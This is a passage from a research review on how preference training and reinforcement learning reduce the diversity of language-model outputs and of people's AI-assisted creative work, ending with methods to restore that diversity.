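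The reinforcement learning stage is also a mixture, combining verifiable rewards with predicted approval. Karouzos and colleagues describe its rewards as verifiable, but Ettinger and colleagues used a language-model judge for general chat, which supplied about 20% of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's. For open-ended requests, the judge scored the quality of an answer without a reference to compare it with. Those scores are predicted approval, although the opinion came from a model rather than a person. Ettinger and colleagues also used no KL penalty at this stage, so we can't infer from the small average changes what RLHF with a penalty would have done.

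Most of the RL-Zero models had only checkable rewards, so their 93% is not evidence about learned approval. One of the six, RL-Zero-General, trained on general-chat prompts from the part of the data that the judge scores. It kept 87% of the base model's diversity, the lowest of the six (calculated from the paper's results for individual tasks). The run trained on programming was almost as low, at 88%, and the one trained on checkable instructions kept 99%.

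On stories, RL-Zero-General kept 97% of the diversity. On a set of general instructions it kept only 49%, but the programming and instruction-following runs, which used no judge, kept only about 55% on the same set. This single run provides no evidence that approval from an AI judge causes a severe collapse by itself. However, the run may have been too short to show one, since its stories were no better than the base model's.

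### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A cleaner experiment would start with a base model that had seen no instruction data and no text from after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers would give copies of it SFT on the same prompts, with answers from three sources:

- many different people;
- a teacher model trained only by SFT on human answers;
- the same teacher after preference optimization on human judgements.

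All three sets should have the same number of answers per prompt and the same average answer length. The researchers could then run DPO twice from each copy, once with real human preferences and once with the winner of each pair chosen by a coin toss. The coin-toss run would use the same answers and training method but no information about which answers people preferred.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
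|---|---|
| After SFT on human answers, the model is much more repetitive than those answers and favours the same ideas as the base model | Pretraining |
| The optimized teacher's answers produce a narrower model than the unoptimized teacher's | Approval inherited through imitation |
| DPO on human preferences narrows the outputs more than DPO on coin tosses | A direct effect of approval |
| DPO on coin tosses narrows the outputs almost as much | The training method |

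More than one of these could be true, and the experiment would show how large each effect is. The researchers should also have people check the quality of the answers, because a model trained on coin tosses might stay varied only because it keeps making mistakes. They should measure typicality with a base model that took no part in the training, to learn whether the surviving answers are more familiar and not just fewer.

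The SFT part need not be expensive, since Fortier and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with fewer than a thousand examples. Collecting new human preferences would cost more. The hardest part may be finding answers written by people rather than language models, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues ran into.

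## Judging whether the loss is harmless

The argument that lost diversity is harmless depends on the claims that most of what post-training removes is bad and that most of the good part survives in another form. Both claims have experimental support.

### One long answer in place of several short ones

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. It used 434 short questions on controversial subjects and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, from online forums and similar sources, with five answers collected to each. The chat model's answers shared more words with each other than the base model's did. On a scale where 1 means that two answers use exactly the same set of words, average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on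 the others. But the chat model's answers were about 11 times as long on the first set and nearly four times as long on the second. GPT-4 also rated them as more helpful, with scores out of 5 rising from 2.2 to 4.8 on the first set and from 3.1 to 4.9 on the second.

The researchers then looked for useful content that had gone missing. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers that contained something the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful. One, for example, was a block of computer data. The helpful answers mostly repeated what the chat answer already contained.

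On the controversial questions, the base model usually argued for "yes" or "no", while the chat model usually presented both sides. Someone who asks the chat model the same question five times therefore sees less variety between answers, but each answer covers more views. Lake and colleagues call this a move to "Overton pluralism", in which a single answer sets out the range of reasonable views.

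This defence is convincing for questions that one long answer can cover, for example by explaining both sides of an argument. It doesn't extend easily to fiction, because a story can't usually have five different plots. Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement either, as with the question about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

The test could also have missed some good answers. If the base model gives a brilliant answer once in 100 attempts, five attempts will include one only about 5% of the time. GPT-4, itself an assistant, may also have marked some answers as unhelpful because they didn't look like an assistant's.

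In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to get a base model to reproduce the chat model's answers without further training. They gave it examples of chat answers and a summary of the answer it was supposed to match. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts was about as similar to the chat answer as two chat answers were to each other. They conclude that post-training selects the useful part of what a base model can already write and adds little to it. However, the summary contained much of the answer's content, which the base model might not have produced unaided.

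### Counting only outputs that are good enough

Suppose a base model tells a coffee joke in 30% of its replies, choosing evenly among 60 jokes, and writes a different piece of nonsense in each of the other 70%. An assistant always tells a joke but chooses evenly among only six. The table shows how many different outputs each model would produce on average.

| Requests | Base model, all outputs | Base model, jokes only | Assistant, jokes only |
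|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 19.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 93.7 | 23.7 | 6.0 |

Excluding low-quality outputs can change which model ranks as more diverse, and so can taking a larger sample. The base model is always more diverse if every output counts, but if only jokes count, the assistant is more diverse for the first 20 requests and the base model is more diverse after that.

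In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found the first kind of reversal in real models. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Their 108 programming prompts described only the input, such as a list of numbers, and let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program met the quality standard if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as different if any of their outputs differed. For 100 story prompts, they used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the stories' quality and overlap.

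The table gives the change in diversity in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.

| Comparison | Programs, ignoring quality | Programs, counting quality | Stories, ignoring quality | Stories, counting quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to preference-trained | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| SFT to preference-trained | −1.86 | +0.77 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

The preference-trained models were less diverse when diversity was measured without regard to quality, but more diverse when the measure took quality into account. For programs, this gain over SFT came mainly from reinforcement learning, since the gain from DPO was small enough that it could be due to chance.

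However, when Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, those from the preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from the SFT models, by 1.31 standard deviations. The preference-trained models still offered more usable variety because many more of their programs worked. A user who wants 32 programs is better off with them, even though training narrowed the range of working programs.

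The programming score counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that produced 16 broken programs and 16 identical working ones would score 0.52 out of 1 with only one usable program. The story score multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a difference of 0.9 score 0.14, while two with a quality of 0.8 each and a difference of 0.4 score 0.26. The second pair scores nearly twice as high despite being less than half as different. The story results may therefore reflect the judge's opinion of the writing more than the variety of the stories.

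### What remains among correct answers

A more direct test is to discard wrong answers and measure how much of the narrowing remains. Karouzos and colleagues did this for the Olmo 3 models on six tasks with checkable answers. For example, if diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among the correct ones, 60% of the loss would remain and the rest would have come from removing errors.

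| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Removing errors explains nearly all of the loss of variety on one programming set and very little of it on instruction following. But the instruction-following test checks only constraints, such as the format of an answer. A badly written answer can pass, so some of the variety lost there may not have been worth keeping.

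The paper's discussion calls the narrowing among correct mathematical answers "modest", which seems to conflict with a share of 57–64%. The two descriptions fit together if "modest" refers to the absolute size. On school mathematics, the base model's correct answers to a problem were worth about 1.7 completely different ones, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the trained models. Most of the loss was real, but there wasn't much variety to lose. (This measure tends to rise with the number of answers, and the base model had only about half as many correct ones, so the true gap is probably somewhat larger.)

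The HumanEval figure may be too low, because it comes from a measure designed for ordinary text. A measure of program structure gave 0.53 for a trained model's correct HumanEval programs. The paper compares this with 0.89 for less heavily trained models, but that score is from MBPP, so the size of the difference on HumanEval is unclear.

Losing a second correct solution may do harm. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) compares a varied set of methods to an investment portfolio. A method that adds nothing on familiar problems may be the only one that works on an unfamiliar problem. If so, tests on familiar problems will overstate how redundant the lost methods are.

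### Better stories that resemble one another

Stories have no correct answers to filter by. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the final Think and Instruct models' stories were 63% less diverse than the base model's, yet they won more than 97% of comparisons against it, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

A judge like this can show that a typical story from the trained models is better, by the judge's standards, than a typical story from the base model. That is plausible because base models often drift off the subject or break down. But the judge, like a rater comparing two answers, can't penalize repetition across a set of stories. AI judges can also overrate AI prose, as in the study by Tutone and colleagues.

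The comparison also leaves out the base model's best work. Even if the base model loses 97% of the time, someone with patience or a good filter could collect the stories that win. To find out whether training removed good stories, researchers could have people pick the base model's stories that are as good as the assistant's, then compare the variety in the two sets.

Some losses can't be seen in a single output. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. Unless the opening made the nurse a man, the typical story was about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when a story began with the nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse a woman. Each story could be excellent even though the collection leaves out male nurses almost entirely. This comparison included no base model, so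 the pattern may come from the training text rather than approval training.

Rios-Sialer also argues that diversity has meaning only in a context, because someone has to decide which differences matter. Losing variety can be harmless, since a block of computer data makes a set of answers more varied without helping anyone. But a quality score can miss a loss that matters, because a score written without male nurses in mind won't fall when they are missing.

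### Many attempts at one problem

Someone who can check answers can ask many times and keep one that works. Researchers measure the chance of success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an assistant solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves another, while a base model solves each in 10% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the assistant solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model 10%. With seven attempts, the base model is slightly ahead, at 52% to 50%. With 50, it almost certainly solves both, while the assistant still solves only one.

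Karouzos and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on HumanEval. Think solved 87.7% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%, a difference of about four problems.

A user who can't check answers can use majority voting, which means taking the most common one. This helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. Suppose a model gives either one right answer or one wrong answer. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote among 15 attempts is right 79% of the time, but if each attempt is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 21% of the time. A user with a checker would almost always find the right answer among the 15 attempts in both cases.

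On school mathematics, a vote among 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to about 80%, and Olmo 3 Think's by only 0.4 points. Think's smaller gain does not show that narrowing did much harm, because Think was already right 93% of the time with one answer.

A fairer comparison is between two models that both got about 49% of algebra problems right. Voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think with its reasoning switched off. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. That variety can't be the direct cause of the larger gain, because voting counts only final answers, so ten different derivations of the number 12 count as ten votes for 12. The pattern of errors matters more. Voting can't help a model that always gets the same half of the problems wrong, but it helps a great deal when a model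 gets every problem right about half the time and its wrong answers vary.

On TruthfulQA, voting reduced accuracy for all the models because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was meant to expose. The base model's accuracy fell too, so post-training can't be the only reason. But if training concentrates a model's answers further on a misconception, users will find it harder to discover the mistake by asking again.

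### The dispute over RLVR

Much of the research on pass@k is about RLVR rather than training on predicted approval. It is still useful for judging whether narrowing does harm, because researchers can check whether the lost answers were correct.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that RLVR models did better than base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. They also read some of the solutions to check that the base models weren't guessing. Of 25 school problems that a base model solved only rarely, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find answers it could already reach, but reduces the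 range of problems it can solve.

Some of those results now look less secure. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. In all four, the base model appeared to overtake the trained one, but none of the nine results was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 31% of attempts and its RLVR version in 12%.

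Chen Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters scored 8 and 11 points higher than their base model with one attempt, but about 2 points lower with 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

The loss came from 2–3% of the problems that the base models could sometimes solve. On these, the trained models settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. The base model had solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the trained models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On average, though, RLVR made hard problems easier.

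In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with their starting models, which had all already learned to reason at length. The trained models improved mostly by finishing within the length limit and answering correctly more reliably. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that at first only the trained models solved, 3.5% still fit that description after further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

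Some loss may also be unavoidable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each strategy is the only one that can solve some problems, any training that raises first-attempt success must lower success on at least one problem. Slocum and colleagues' geometry problem, which could be solved only with coordinates, shows how this can happen. The result doesn't hold if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. It also assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, so it leaves open whether training can teach a model a new strategy or make an old one work better.

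Some studies suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of the problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. It solved 33 problems that the SFT version didn't, and missed only one that the SFT version solved. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if SFT has taught each skill first. But in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), models that had learned only single steps never learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Models that could already combine steps did improve, but the improvement disappeared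 by 512 attempts.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, because every attempt receives the same reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by first showing the model a teacher's solutions to 20 hard problems in each round of training. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The new solution methods may have come from the teacher, and reinforcement learning may only have made them reliable.

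In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* said it was still debated whether RLVR teaches new abilities. The evidence best supports the view that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, though some models do learn to solve new problems. The most careful tests find only a small drop in the number of problems a model can solve. All the models in these tests have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the results could differ for the largest commercial systems. Narrowing can also go too far, since *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports sudden drops in accuracy late in training, after the models had concentrated on a single strategy.

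### New mathematics

A proof or counterexample that nobody has found before is new by any reasonable standard. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

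In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao discussed a result found with Fable, a model from Anthropic. Under the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

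These results refute the strongest version of the worry, that a post-trained model can only rearrange what people have already written. Fable, an assistant with extensive post-training, helped produce something specialists had missed for decades.

Discoveries made by systems that try thousands of times don't show that approval training leaves novelty intact. Such a system needs only one attempt to succeed, so it can repeat itself a great deal and still make a discovery. To measure how much novelty approval training removes, someone would have to give the same open problems to a model before and after preference optimization, with the same number of attempts.

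A strange proof also counts as much as a familiar one if it is valid, even if a typical rater would have disliked it. But when a strange story gets a low score, no calculation can show that the score was wrong, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of whether assistants are losing good stories.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. We would expect this gap if predicted approval were a poor guide to the best open-ended work, but also if verifiable tasks were easier to train on. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that approval training caused it.

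### Where narrowing helps and where it harms

The table sorts requests by whether narrowing helps or harms the user. Some of its judgements are based on the experiments above, but those about single stories, lists of options and random choices are based mainly on what the user wants.

| Request | Effect of narrowing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or calculation with one right answer | Helps, unless the favourite answer is wrong | Fewer errors, but asking again is less likely to reveal a misconception |
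| One working program | Mostly helps | Much of the lost variety was broken code, though 38% of the loss persisted among correct programs on MBPP |
| A summary of an article | Helps a single reader | Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss of diversity alongside much better ratings from an AI judge |
| An overview of a disputed question | Usually helps | One long answer can present several views, as Lake and colleagues found |
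| One story, joke or toast | Does little harm | The user never sees the versions that disappeared |
| Names, plots or ideas to choose from | Harms | The user needs options that differ |
| A hard problem with a reliable checker | Harms if the only working method disappears | Chen Yang found this on a small share of problems |
| Characters or stories for a large audience | Harms | Each can be good while the whole set leaves people or ideas out |
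| A random choice or a simulated survey | Harms | The user wants the spread of answers itself |

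## Measuring effects on human writing and ideas

Suppose people who think up their own story plots choose evenly among 100 plots, while an assistant suggests only ten of those 100. Anyone who asks the assistant gets a decent plot and has no reason to complain. But two people working alone will have the same plot 1% of the time, and two people who both use the assistant's plots will have the same one 10% of the time. If a share *s* of all writers use its plots, the chance that two writers picked at random have the same one is

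$$P(\text{match}) = 0.01 + 0.09\,s^2$$

| Writers who use the assistant's plots | Chance that two writers match | Equally likely plots that would give this chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 100 |
| A quarter | 1.6% | 64 |
| Half | 3.3% | 31 |
| All | 10% | 10 |

The change would be visible to a magazine editor who receives all the stories, but not to the writers. The loss of variety matters most when a group needs to try different things. If a hundred research teams follow the same promising suggestion and it fails, nobody has tested the alternatives. Rios-Sialer argues that many such losses, each of which looks small, could together gradually reduce human influence over culture.

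Researchers measure these effects by giving people the same task with and without a model, then comparing each person's work with the work of others in the same group. Comparing a person's ideas only with that person's other ideas would miss any increase in similarity between people.

### Three early experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without help. The rest could ask GPT-4 for three-sentence starting ideas, some for only one and others for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing which writers had access to AI.

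Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on the Divergent Association Task. But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with five, about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories. Each rater read only six stories, so raters could still find each one novel.

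*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) measured the variety of each person's ideas separately from the variety across people. Its 33 participants did tasks such as suggesting how to make a stuffed toy more fun, or what would happen if fog hid everything but people's feet. Each participant used ChatGPT for half of the tasks and, for the other half, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with vague advice such as "Turn it upside down".

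People's ideas were closer to the average of everyone's ideas when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards (a distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28). Each person's list was about as varied with either tool, and covered 27% more categories with ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas, rather than making each person fixate on one kind of idea. This is weak evidence by itself because the sample was small and the p-value was 0.038. Nobody worked without a tool, so the cards may have added variety rather than ChatGPT removing it.

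The third experiment comes closest to testing preference training. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. Pressing Tab brought up five possible continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore.

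| | Alone | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text written by the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity between different writers' main points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Main points that were distinct (at one of four thresholds) | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Writers used the two models about equally, accepting roughly 70% of suggestions from each, but only the trained model made essays significantly more alike. The extra similarity came mainly from the trained model's text. The phrases people wrote themselves were no more repetitive with a model's help than without it.

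Sharing a model can't explain the difference between the two conditions, because everyone in one used the same base model and everyone in the other used the same trained model. But davinci is the wrong base model for text-davinci-003, a problem that also arose in the 2022 dispute over mode collapse, and text-davinci-003's post-training probably also included SFT. The result is good evidence that post-training can make people's work more alike, but it doesn't show which stage was responsible. The base model also raised the similarity score, by about a third as much as the trained model did. That increase could be due to chance, but a larger study might find that sharing a base model has a small effect too.

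### How large the effect is

Two later reviews combine results from many experiments. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on measures of creativity, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and also found that AI made people's work more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the effect as small, and a conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports it as 0.33 standard deviations.

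If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.86 means that 73% of the time, a piece made with AI resembles other people's work more than a piece made without it. An effect of 0.33 lowers this to 59%, and it would be 50% if AI made no difference. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide because it draws on more studies of this question. The diversity studies listed by Holzner and colleagues also include one that compared human stories with stories by 60 language models, so it didn't measure what happens when people use AI.

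The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. In one such open task, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, 2024) asked 460 people for creative uses of objects such as a shoe or a tire. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. While they had this help, the two assisted groups produced ideas that were no more alike than those of the unaided group.

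This may be partly because the researchers gave each person a random seven ideas from a pool of 20, so two people often saw different suggestions. People also submitted fewer ideas than they were shown, perhaps because they preferred their own. In the plot example, random selection would make the assistant more varied and submitting fewer of its ideas would reduce *s*, so both would keep the number of matches low.

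The individual gain doesn't always appear either. In an experiment with 844 participants, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found that seeing AI ideas did not make people's own ideas more creative. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) found no significant differences between students with different amounts of access to a model, but this is weak evidence because its sample was too small to detect any but very large effects on grades.

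### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer reviewed compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that these studies found a small but significant fall in diversity. There were few such studies, and other changes in what people write about could also explain the fall.

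College admissions essays show a larger gap. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 essays in which each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra GPT-4 essay. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much diversity. These comparisons show what might happen if applicants let GPT-4 write the whole essay, but not how much variety disappears when applicants write a draft and ask for suggestions.

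*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes a crowdsourcing contest that measured novelty rather than similarity. People working alone submitted more novel solutions than people working with AI, but the AI-assisted solutions scored higher for feasibility and value. The novelty result for short stories was the opposite. One possible reason is that many of Doshi and Hauser's writers had little creative skill, whereas people who choose to enter a contest may already have good ideas.

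The largest dataset on research topics covers 67.9 million papers from 1980 to 2024. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites the study of these papers as another case in which AI helps individuals while narrowing what the group does. But the study counts many kinds of AI, including older machine-learning methods for analysing data. Most of these have nothing to do with predicted approval, and they may draw scientists toward the same topics because they work best where there is plenty of data.

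### After people stop using the model

If a model only adds similar text to people's work, variety should return when they stop using it, but it might not if they have learned to think in similar ways. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students through a seven-day experiment and surveyed them again 30 days later. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity once they worked without it, but their ideas remained more alike.

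Kumar and colleagues found something similar over a much shorter period. After three rounds with or without help from GPT-4o, everyone played the game Snake for a minute and then listed uses for a new object on their own. People who had seen GPT-4o's strategies came up with ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had never had help. People who had seen its ready-made ideas showed no significant loss of originality.

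The strategies came from SCAMPER, an existing brainstorming technique that the researchers had told GPT-4o to use. A teacher who gave a whole class the same seven strategies might have had the same effect. This result supports the idea that people can keep using a shared method after they stop using the tool that taught it, but it is not evidence about preference training. de Rooij and Biskjaer also found what they call preliminary evidence of persistence in the studies they combined. The longest gap in any of these experiments was a month, and that experiment had only 61 participants.

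### Whether choosing, editing and prompting restore variety

Most people don't simply copy what a model writes. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, only one person pasted in a whole reply unchanged, and nearly two-thirds wrote down some ideas of their own before consulting ChatGPT. Their final ideas were still about as similar to one another as those of people who went straight to ChatGPT, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from starting with one's own ideas.

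*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) tested the effect of human control more directly. In the study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next, under one of three randomly assigned sets of rules. The table shows how closely each story resembled the average of the others in its group.

| Who did the work | Similarity |
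|---|---|
| Student alone | 0.647 |
| Student chose the idea and outline, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| AI did everything, student approved or rejected | 0.779 |

When students supplied the idea and outline, the increase over working alone was about half as large as when they only approved the AI's work. The mix of genres also became no more uniform in the two groups where students helped to plan the story. So choosing and editing do preserve variety, but approving or rejecting finished text preserves much less than deciding what the story is about. Even the most independent students wrote more similar stories than they had alone. (All of them wrote without AI first, so practice or tiredness may account for part of that increase. It can't explain the differences between the three groups.)

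Different prompts could also lead to different outputs, but people often use the same ones. Of the 36 people Anderson and colleagues recruited, 31 pasted the task into ChatGPT word for word. Those who tried more inventive prompts, such as asking it to answer as an athlete, did not have noticeably more varied ideas. For rewriting, the prompt seems to matter little. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) asked models to improve a text's clarity, fluency, polish or structure, and each request made the complexity of different people's writing more uniform. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), that research covered 880,000 texts and found that their core content stayed the same.

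A prompt that asks for variety can work better. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to make each response stand out from others the same task might produce. All three models' outputs became more varied, and automatic quality scores rose too. This shows that users could get more variety from current models, but the experiment involved no human writers, so it doesn't show whether they do in practice.

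### Earlier tools and readers who want something different

Earlier writing tools also made people's work more alike. Padmakumar and He cite an experiment in which predictive keyboards led people to write shorter image captions with fewer rare words. Outside writing, *AI and jobs* describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved but converged on similar openings.

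These cases show that a tool can narrow what people do without any training on human approval. The narrowing could still be harmful, and language models could have a larger effect than a keyboard because they can supply a story's plot, not just suggest the next word. Chess players may also have good reason to converge if some openings win more often, but there is no single best plot for a story.

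Readers might correct the problem by rewarding work that stands out, as listeners and scientists sometimes do. That incentive alone doesn't seem to be enough. Anderson and colleagues told participants to seek ideas nobody else would think of, and ChatGPT users still converged, though they couldn't know which suggestions others were getting. In a real market, writers could see what others had published and avoid it, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. The crowdsourcing contest suggests another difficulty, because a judge who cares more about value than novelty would often choose the AI-assisted solutions.

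### Preference training or one shared model

Using the same AI model makes people's work more alike only if the model's outputs are less varied than their own work, or if everyone sees the same few outputs. The researcher Lennart Meincke, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, says it is unsurprising that AI produces fewer distinct ideas, since they all come from "the same underlying distribution". But a shared distribution can be broad. If the assistant in the plot example chose evenly among all 100 plots, two writers using it would get the same plot 1% of the time.

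Preference training could explain why the model is less varied, but so could SFT or the preferences a model learns in pretraining. Most of these experiments can't distinguish between these causes. Doshi and Hauser, Anderson and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Hosanagar and Ahn all compared a finished assistant with no AI or with a different kind of tool. The field studies have the same limitation, and combining them in a review doesn't remove it. Only Padmakumar and He also gave people a base model.

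Using several companies' assistants wouldn't settle the question either, because different models often give similar answers. A better test would repeat Padmakumar and He's experiment with the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of one open model, such as Olmo 3, and have each writer use all three through the same interface. If essays became more alike with the SFT checkpoint, but no more alike with the DPO checkpoint than with the SFT one, preference optimization would not be the direct cause. The researchers would also need to track how much of each model's text people kept, because a better model can make essays more alike just because people keep more of its text.

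## Restoring diversity and checking that the remedy works

A user of a finished assistant can change only the prompt and a few settings, while a developer can also change the model's weights, objective or training data. Changing the prompt takes much less work, but it restores diversity only if the model can still produce the answers it no longer gives by default.

### Asking for several answers at once

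In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues replace "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. They send this request six times to collect 30 jokes. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a varied set when the request is for several jokes with probabilities, rather than the "mugged" pun it gives when asked for one joke.

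They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. Diversity, measured by embedding distance, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as when they asked for one output at a time. They also followed the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model through its training stages on the poem task. The base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After DPO, it scored 10.8% with the ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling, which the paper reports as 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The ordinary prompt kept 23.8%, so verbalized sampling recovered a little over half of the diversity lost in training.

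An AI judge rated smaller models' writing lower when they had to produce several answers with a probability for each. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. Their writing even improved when they were asked to think step by step first. Quality also fell when models had to give too many answers to a single request.

Another experiment, which didn't depend on a judge's taste, showed that at least some of the added variety was useful. Two models each wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, and the researchers trained smaller models on solutions to them. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from ordinary lists raised it to 34.3% and questions from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

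### Whether the probabilities help

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and for their probabilities. To separate the effects of these two requests, Zhang and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked only for a list of answers. In their study, people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

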